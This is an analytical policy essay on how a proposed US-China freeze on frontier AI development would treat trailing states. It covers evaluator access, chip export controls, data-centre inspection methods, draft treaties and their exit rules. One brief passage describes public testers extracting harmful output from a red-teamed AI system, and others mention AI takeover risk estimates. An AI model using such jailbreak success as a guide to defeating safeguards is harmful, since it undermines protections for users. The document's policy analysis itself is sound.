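These delays set Anthropic back but may have barely harmed the United States. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. If Anthropic slows down and Google overtakes it, the American lead over China stays the same. Beijing can reasonably conclude from the delays that some American developers are worried about their own systems, but it learns nothing about what the American government would give up.

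### How much the evaluators may see

A company that admits outside evaluators gives up some of its secrecy. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted in September that admitting them was the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone, since every slowdown in Amodei's plan depended on other companies or governments.

Anthropic began to keep the promise on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-level access for a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand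 narrow redactions, and METR may publicly challenge the redactions.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which began before this arrangement, shows how much redactions can matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the study harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but a Chinese official still has no way to test METR's conclusion.

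Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is less reassuring. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers the access they grant far short of an employee's. One team of six will stay for four months and another for six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently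 fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

These evaluators answer some of a trailing state's questions about the danger. But American companies chose them and can end their access, and none represents a foreign government.

### What the year's restraint tells Beijing

| Step | What it cost | Who can reverse it | Whom it binds | Can Beijing check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
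| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of work on its best models | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of one model | OpenAI | OpenAI | It can see that there was no release, but not how OpenAI uses the model internally |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on one model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only through company documents |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new model in some research | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
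| METR's access to Anthropic | Some secrecy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Only through redacted reports |

None of these steps binds the United States, and the companies say this is a weakness. In June OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei wrote in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance by companies. The U.S. government, which would have to pass and enforce such a law, was promising not to slow AI down. If Beijing thought at the start of the year that there was a 20 percent chance Washington would want a freeze for safety's sake, it had little reason to raise that estimate by the end of the year.

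Anthropic's recent history also shows how easily a company can drop a commitment to restrain itself. Its safety policy used to require it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it abandoned that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company suffered little for the change. Nine months later, investors paid $81.3 billion for its shares in what UA.News calls the largest stock market listing in history.

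Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was advocating a pause, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. An insincere company risks little by offering to stop if everyone else does, because it can be fairly sure that someone will refuse. But a sincere company might make the same offer, since by stopping alone it could lose its place without making anyone safer.

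### Chip controls as evidence of motive

The clearest costly signals from the United States concern its wish to stay ahead. That wish is probably sincere, since American companies are losing business to keep a rival behind. Chipmakers lose sales because of the export controls, and Anthropic gives up customers by refusing to serve any company under majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operates.

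They have also been open about their reasons. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that China knew it was behind in chips and chipmaking, and that the main question for American policy was how to "keep it that way for as long as possible". Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026), its May paper on the contest with China, that it hoped to "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In its preferred scenario, American companies would reach capabilities in 2028 that China would not have until 2029 or 2030. The lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade as well as AI.

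The paper also argues that safety would suffer if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones, because companies on both sides would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to restrain them. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025. A leader that sincerely feared a catastrophe and thought its rival careless would want chip controls too.

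The controls are therefore weak evidence that the leader is lying about the danger. Suppose a sincere leader would tighten them 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 95 percent of the time. A trailing state that was 60 percent sure of the leader's sincerity would be 56 percent sure after seeing the controls tightened. But the controls are strong evidence that the leader has a second motive, which would outlast the danger, so the trailing state should closely examine any part of a freeze that fixes the ranking.

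Washington could show whether its controls serve safety or its own lead by offering to relax some of them if China accepts inspected limits on what it builds. If the controls exist for safety, the United States should be willing to make this exchange, because the inspections would reduce much of the same risk. A leader that refuses the exchange on any terms is probably protecting its lead. If Washington worries that chips, once sold, would stay in China after the agreement collapsed, it could instead rent out computing power in inspected data centres that it can switch off.

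Amodei's plan offers no such exchange, and his November essay supported three further bills to tighten the controls, according to thezvi. The policy adviser Falcucci, in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepted that the controls might be sound but thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He proposed starting from what both sides stand to lose. The leader would give up nothing by softening its language, so doing so would not show good faith, but it might help a Chinese official defend a reply at home.

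### Stronger steps, from least to most convincing

The American government could stop first by ordering every American company to suspend its largest training runs for two months from a fixed date, and invite China to respond. This would bind the state, and the country would give up more than if a single company paused, because rivals such as Google would have to pause too. It is still the weakest of the stronger steps, because companies could spend the two months collecting data and improving their methods, then restart. Without inspectors, Chinese officials also could not be sure that the companies had stopped.

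Opening American data centres to inspection before asking China to do the same would be more convincing. It would also reverse the order of the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union had to disclose its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. Inspection is unusually useful as a signal because it mostly burdens governments that intend to cheat. They lose the chance to break the limit unnoticed, whereas a government that intends to keep it loses some secrecy. Because of this difference, a rival can learn more about the leader's intentions from inspection than from a halt that sets the leader back just as much.

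The leader would be most convincing if it gave up part of its advantage. It could accept a common ceiling, place a larger share of its chips under outside control than its rival does, or hand over the results of its safety research. Gorbachev did something similar when he agreed that the Soviet Union would destroy more missiles than the United States. A leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have almost no reason to do any of this, although it might share safety research because it also fears other people's accidents.

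These steps would work best in combination. Suppose a leader took a second act with the same probabilities as the one in the worked example, and its reasons for the two acts were independent. Belief would then rise from 60 percent to 90. In reality the reasons would overlap, so the rise would be smaller. This is a reason to combine different kinds of act, such as a halt and an inspection, instead of repeating the same one.

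### What inspectors could establish now

The value of a promise to allow inspections depends on how much the inspectors can find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other. Inspectors with physical access could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The study recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could also estimate where future chips are from how quickly they answer signals from servers in known places, though the chips would need better protection against tampering.

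Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is for the data centre to record what each chip did and for inspectors to rerun a sample of the jobs to check the records. Everyone can then calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The two states in the breakout example had 400,000 and 100,000 chips, and training the forbidden model took 1.2 million chip-months. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of the work on each side, the leader has the equivalent of 20,000 unexplained chips and would need five years to train the model in secret. The trailing state has 5,000 and would need 20 years. To give both sides the same 20 years of protection, inspectors would have to account for 98.75 percent of the leader's work. Identical inspections would therefore favour the leader, and a leader that volunteered for the stricter standard would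 give useful evidence that its concern about catastrophe is sincere.

Repeating the jobs requires computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and nobody has built them yet. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. The chips training a large model must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering customers' questions requires very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the flow of data between the groups. That would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Secure processors attached to each chip could do more, and they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Most of the other methods were years from ready.

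The study concentrates on large training runs, but much of the recent progress came from elsewhere. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research, The Indian Express reports. Inspectors could confirm that neither country had started a large training run while both continued to improve their models in smaller experiments. They would have to talk to people to detect those improvements. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well for many kinds of promises, and METR's arrangement at Anthropic could be a small trial of this approach.

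In late 2026, inspectors could tell Beijing with some confidence how many chips an American data centre held and whether they had moved. They could say much less about what the chips were doing, and almost nothing about whether a company had slowed its research. The United States would know equally little about China.

### The risk that a rival takes advantage

A leader that holds back enough to convince a rival may also lose its lead. If the United States stopped alone for six or seven months and China kept up its pace, the two would be about level. China would probably slow down too, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from, but then the United States would give up less of its lead by halting, which would make the halt less convincing.

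Anthropic made the leader's case in June, arguing that a company that pauses alone mostly hands the lead to whoever continues, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Amodei added in November that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The Soviet biological programme shows that this fear is reasonable, because Moscow spent the years after Nixon's renunciation building the weapons he had given up. The United States still had nuclear weapons to protect it, but the leader in AI might have no equivalent.

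A sincere leader may therefore refuse to make a large sacrifice. The worked example gives such a leader only a 60 percent chance of making one, and a trailing state would be wrong to treat every refusal as proof of bad faith. But if the leader considers every convincing act too dangerous, the trailing state has only the leader's words to go on, and these raise its estimate that the leader is sincere by about two percentage points.

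Osgood's method reduces the risk, particularly if the leader begins by giving up some secrecy but none of its capabilities. No American company or official used it in 2026. The companies addressed their pauses to customers, investors and Congress, and none asked China for a specific step in return.

The United States could open one large data centre to inspectors from a neutral country such as Singapore for three months, publish what they found and ask China to open one of its own. The inspectors would learn how many chips were there and how the operators had connected them, but nothing about how to build a better model. If China agreed, the next step could be larger. If it refused, the United States would still have its lead, and governments such as Kenya's would have seen that China had declined.

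## How current proposals treat the states that are behind

By early December 2026 no government had proposed a freeze, but researchers had written several plans for one. The plans differ in what they offer China, and most offer much less to countries such as Kenya.

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, because they think it could kill everyone. Finke starts from a similar limit but focuses mainly on how it should end. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends this course but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo,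 whose team wrote the plan, put its chance of happening at 5 to 20 percent. In the fourth proposal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argue that the United States should be ready to use a threat to bring China into a mutual slowdown.

### Whether the gap would persist

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and require permission for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so its makers could not legally build it again. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

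The limit is the same for every country, but it is well below what the best existing models used, so it would roughly preserve the ranking at the time of signing. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would lose the chance to extend their lead, but they would keep their best models. Other countries could use those models only if the owners allowed it.

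A trailing state might still catch up by finding ways to train better models within the limit. Scher and colleagues say the computing needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. But they would also restrict the research that produces such gains, along with advances in making AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI, and Chinese factories are behind it. Chinese engineers could go on learning to do what TSMC already does if "advances" means methods that are new to the world, but they would have to stop if it means methods that are new to China.

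Finke proposes a single cap on computing power for NATO and China, which would let China train models as large as the American ones if it had the chips. The cap doesn't limit methods, so the side with better ones could stay ahead. He assumes the United States starts about seven months ahead, and the cap alone would neither protect nor close that lead.

Plan A would let development continue for longer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work. If both countries may develop AI up to that level, the same limit applies to both, and China would have years to reach it. Until then, a cap-and-trade scheme for computing power would limit growth to one doubling a year. Such a scheme sets a total and lets permit holders trade, so it matters a lot who gets the first permits. If governments allocate them in proportion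 to the chips each side already has, the United States would start with most of the permits.

The same group's proposals for American regulation, published in August 2026, protect the lead more openly. In an illustrative example from AI Futures Project, experts put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development continues at full speed, and at about 40 percent if regulators limit the risk "while staying ahead of China". The group wants to move to international rules as soon as possible. But people in Beijing and Nairobi would share the 40 percent risk, part of which the United States would be accepting to stay ahead.

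### Inspections and penalties

Scher and colleagues propose inspecting the leader closely. Every country would have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into declared sites. A large group is one with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need prior written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. An American company would therefore need China's permission to train even a medium-sized model. No American company or official offered anything comparable in 2026.

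Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the governing Executive Council would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its only members at first, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres. They concede that other parties may think this unfair.

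The Council could respond to a violation by ordering a country to give up chips or calling for sanctions. These decisions would apparently also need consensus, so the Council could not punish either of its members without that member's vote. However, any party could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but could go on to sabotage or bomb the data centres. In practice, the United States and China would keep to the agreement out of fear of each other.

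Plan A makes that fear its main safeguard. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, describes a stalemate in which each country can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts losing its own. The stalemate might restrain the leader more, since the leader has more chips to lose. In the weaker of Finke's two arrangements, which relies mostly on reputation, violations might also lead to sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

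### What China would receive

China would probably get more chips under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, whereas the United States currently restricts sales to China. China could use the extra chips to serve more customers with its existing models, but not to train larger ones. Sales of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could keep its export controls on that equipment indefinitely.

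China would also get all the information that inspectors collected in American data centres and a veto over the Council's decisions. A government that fears a sudden American advance might value these more than the chips. Finke offers China a vote on the conditions for relaxing the limit and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Plan A also promises wealth. One of its footnotes, quoted by a reader below the AI Futures Project's announcement, projects that the average person would become about 200 times richer during the 2030s, partly because of a "Citizen's Dividend". That would be a large return for accepting second place, but the average could rise that much even if people in some countries gained very little. A trailing state would therefore want to know who pays the dividend and whether the payer could stop it.

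### Who decides that the danger has passed

A freeze with identical limits can still preserve a lead if the leader controls when it ends. The leader's power depends on what happens when the parties disagree:

| Rule | Can the leader alone prolong the freeze? | Can the leader alone end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits stay until all agree to lift them | Yes | No |
| Limits lapse unless all agree to renew them | No | Yes, at the renewal date |
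| Any party may withdraw after giving notice | No | Yes, if its withdrawal brings down the freeze |
| An independent body decides | No | No |

Scher and colleagues use the first rule. They want the freeze to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the Council's approval. Raising the limits permanently would require both the United States and China to vote for it, so either could prolong the freeze alone.

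The two countries have equal vetoes but would probably want to use them at different times. Suppose both agree that resuming the race would initially carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, that safety research lowers this by three points a year, and that the freeze itself carries a 5 percent risk. If China values second place under the freeze at 85 percent of what racing would bring without a catastrophe, staying in the freeze is worth 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. China should want to resume once the risk of racing falls below 19 percent, which happens in the fourth year. If the United States values first place under the freeze at 95 percent, staying is worth about 0.90, and it should want to wait until the risk falls below 10 percent, in the seventh year. For three years, the United States would block a restart that China thought overdue, even though both were honest and agreed about the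 risk.

If the two countries were level and valued the freeze equally, they would choose the same date to end it. The gap between them is therefore one cause of the dispute over timing. A leader with far more chips might also want to end the freeze sooner than its rival, because it might expect to win the race that follows. China could then use its veto to protect itself from an early race.

The leader could also influence the evidence for ending the freeze. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it when, among other things, researchers have solved misalignment problems for years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The most informative experiments would probably use the most capable models, which belong to American companies. If those companies withheld results, experts elsewhere might never become confident enough to agree.

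Finke warns that someone may try to keep a freeze in place after the danger has passed. If the parties agreed to lift the limits once AI stopped causing serious incidents, a state that preferred the freeze could cause incidents itself. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few more might not look suspicious.

Technical tests would be harder to fake, but the result can depend on who runs them. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total. No tester got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that chose the testers could make the same system look ready or unready.

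Scher and colleagues also suggest creating a single AI project under global monitoring before the freeze ends. But Finke argues that any state the project must include gains considerable power to keep the freeze in force. The United States could prolong its lead just by staying out.

Finke himself proposes a fixed period of five years, and the parties would have to agree to the conditions that his new organisation proposed. If they failed to, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the treaty end. The leader could not prolong this freeze alone, but it could refuse an extension. Finke expects companies to prepare for the end date, and those with the most chips would have the most resources for doing so.

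He also mentions a version in which only some of the parties would have to agree. China would be one of 33 parties, and the other 32 all belong to the same American-led alliance. If the deciding group did not have to include China, the United States and its allies could settle the conditions without China's agreement. China should therefore care at least as much about who belongs to that group as about whether the limit lasts five years or seven.

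The right to withdraw helps the leader when it no longer wants to be bound by the limit. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, citing threats from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal.

A trailing state can use the same right when it no longer accepts its rank. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. In 1934 Japan asked for a common upper limit instead. When the other two refused, it gave notice that it was ending the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Japan was already designing the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, so it may not have wanted any limit that the others could accept.

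Removing the right to withdraw would not make the leader and the trailing state equal. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. The parties can end the treaty at any time if they all agree, so any one of them, including the leader, can keep it in force by refusing.

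The critic who asked whether Plan A is really a deal objects mainly that the plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's chips but has no procedure for making decisions. This omission matters especially because, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the plan ends with humans handing control to AI systems once they judge them to be aligned. If American companies had built those systems, the United States might keep its lead for good, so China would want an equal say in deciding whether the systems are aligned.

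A trailing state should also ask whether the leader's government can keep its commitments for a decade. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan imagines an alarmed president quickly taking control of private laboratories. Congress controls federal spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China could therefore sign an agreement that the president had no power to carry out.

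### Whether China would refuse, and what a threat can achieve

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. China's reaction to Amodei's essay supports this premise, as does an anecdote in a Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). At a meeting in Beijing, the columnist reminded someone that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of a government's views, but it suggests a fear that the weaker partner in such an arrangement will keep getting weaker.

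Some American hawks expect the opposite, that China would sign readily and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in the most capable models and in chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. Both predictions could be right, because China might welcome limits that nobody could check but reject inspected limits that kept it in second place.

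The word "permanently" also makes the premise easier to accept. China tolerated having a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States for decades, and it might tolerate a gap in AI that it expected to close.

Goldstein and Salib would overcome China's reluctance with what they call "the threat of throttling". Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, can be read as an exchange in which Washington gives up some means of holding China back and China agrees to slow down. They had sounded more conciliatory the year before, after a Chinese model matched recent American ones. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) called international collaboration the rational American response.

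Whether such a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the situation it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in "Coercion" (1969) that a threat makes someone worse off for refusing than they could normally expect to be, while an offer makes them better off for accepting. A promise to relax chip controls in return for a slowdown is an offer compared with the situation in 2026, but it looks more like a promise to stop hurting China when compared with 2021, before the United States introduced its broad controls. A warning of new restrictions would be a threat by either comparison.

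Consent under threat cannot by itself make a rule legitimate, because a state may prefer the terms to the punishment without finding them acceptable. But a threat does not necessarily make a rule illegitimate. People pay taxes partly because they could be prosecuted, yet they may have good reason to support the tax, and the threat assures each of them that others will pay too. The legitimacy of a freeze that China signs under threat depends on whether China would have sufficient reason to accept the same terms without the threat. It might have sufficient reason to accept a mutual limit even if, without enforcement, it would leave others to bear the limit. If the terms kept China permanently second and the threat was its only reason to sign, the freeze would not be legitimate.

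A threat may also produce an agreement that does not last. Suppose China puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent in a race and 5 percent under a freeze, and values second place at 85 percent of what racing would bring. Racing is then worth 0.90 to China and the freeze about 0.81, so it should refuse. If throttling its chip supply would cut the value of racing by 15 percent, racing is worth only about 0.77, and China should sign. But China's view of the danger would be the same as before, so once its own factories could replace the missing chips, racing would be worth 0.90 again and China would have reason to leave. If the deal instead let China reach the American level, and China valued that at 95 percent, the deal would be worth slightly more than 0.90, and China would have reason to sign without being threatened, and to stay.

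China could make threats of its own. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that Washington has been seeking access to Chinese critical minerals and magnets. If an American threat led China to cut off these supplies, a trade war could follow, and countries outside the dispute would suffer too.

Poorer states have long worried about agreements of this kind. At the conference that completed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, 19 countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America proposed that political or economic pressure should make a treaty void, as military force does. Western governments opposed this. The conference settled for a declaration that condemned such pressure but did not invalidate treaties obtained through it.

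### Countries outside the pair

The United States and China could reach an agreement that is fair to both of them and still impose it on everyone else. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join the agreement they propose, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in reluctant ones.

Kenya would gain something by joining. It could buy AI chips, Council members would pay the agreement's regular budget, and the draft encourages the development of AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease. A university in Nairobi with 16 H100 chips could train a model for about a week before it needed permission. To train anything larger, it would need the approval of an American and a Chinese inspector. Kenya could ask for a surprise inspection of an American data centre, but the United States could block it. The Council might invite Kenya to speak at a meeting but would not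 have to give it a vote.

Staying out would be much worse. The Council's technical body would control the sale to non-members of any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, even ordinary ones such as the processors in most phones and laptops. It would normally block all sales of AI chips to them. Scher and colleagues justify attacks on dangerous projects in non-member countries as self-defence, and members would promise not to retaliate for attacks that met the draft's conditions. If an American strike hit a data centre in Nairobi, the Council could apparently find it disproportionate only if the United States agreed.

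Finke's plan would at first exempt countries outside NATO and China from the cap, though he expects the signatories to press them to join. If a non-member such as India merely acquired enough chips to train at the limit, the signatories could have grounds to leave the freeze. Friedman argues that Plan A too easily assumes the rest of the world will take part, and that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states.

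The United States has already restricted access to AI chips for countries other than China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the Biden administration had extended its restrictions on the best chips to other countries, including some in the Middle East. In January 2025 the administration announced a system that gave about 18 allies nearly free access, capped sales to most other countries and barred China and several more. Poland, a NATO member, protested at being put in the capped group. The Trump administration cancelled the system that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. That would help those three, but it also shows that a country's access can depend on its usefulness to Washington.

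In public, governments without frontier AI have mostly talked about access to AI. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly that called for help in building AI capacity and for fair treatment in the AI business. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance was also about ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. A freeze that kept chips from non-members would conflict with what these governments asked for, although one that guaranteed access to safe systems might not.

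States that are behind have also acknowledged the danger, and some of the demand for limits comes from their citizens. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Brazil joined the United States and China in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and his colleagues addressed poorer countries directly in "Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI" (2024). In September 2025 the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced at the UN an appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

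Defenders of a freeze can answer that these countries would be protected too. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a child in Kenya has as much to gain from preventing it as a child in California. Kenya would also give up little in the next few years, because it has no prospect of training a frontier model in that time. This is a strong reason for Kenya to want a freeze. It may even justify enforcing the freeze against a country that never signed, if that country's project endangers the rest.

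The answer justifies the limit, but it doesn't justify letting the two powers alone decide when the limit ends. Kenyans would be just as well protected if other countries had a say. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that a small Council can act quickly. Speed matters in an emergency, but the head of the technical body could already tighten the limits for 30 days. Deciding that the danger has passed may take years, which leaves plenty of time to consult more than two governments.

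Without such a say, a country such as Kenya would depend on two states that both benefit from staying ahead of it. Scher and colleagues would let the Council add members, which they expect to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands would have a good claim to a seat because its company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, but Kenya would have to rely on the existing members' goodwill.
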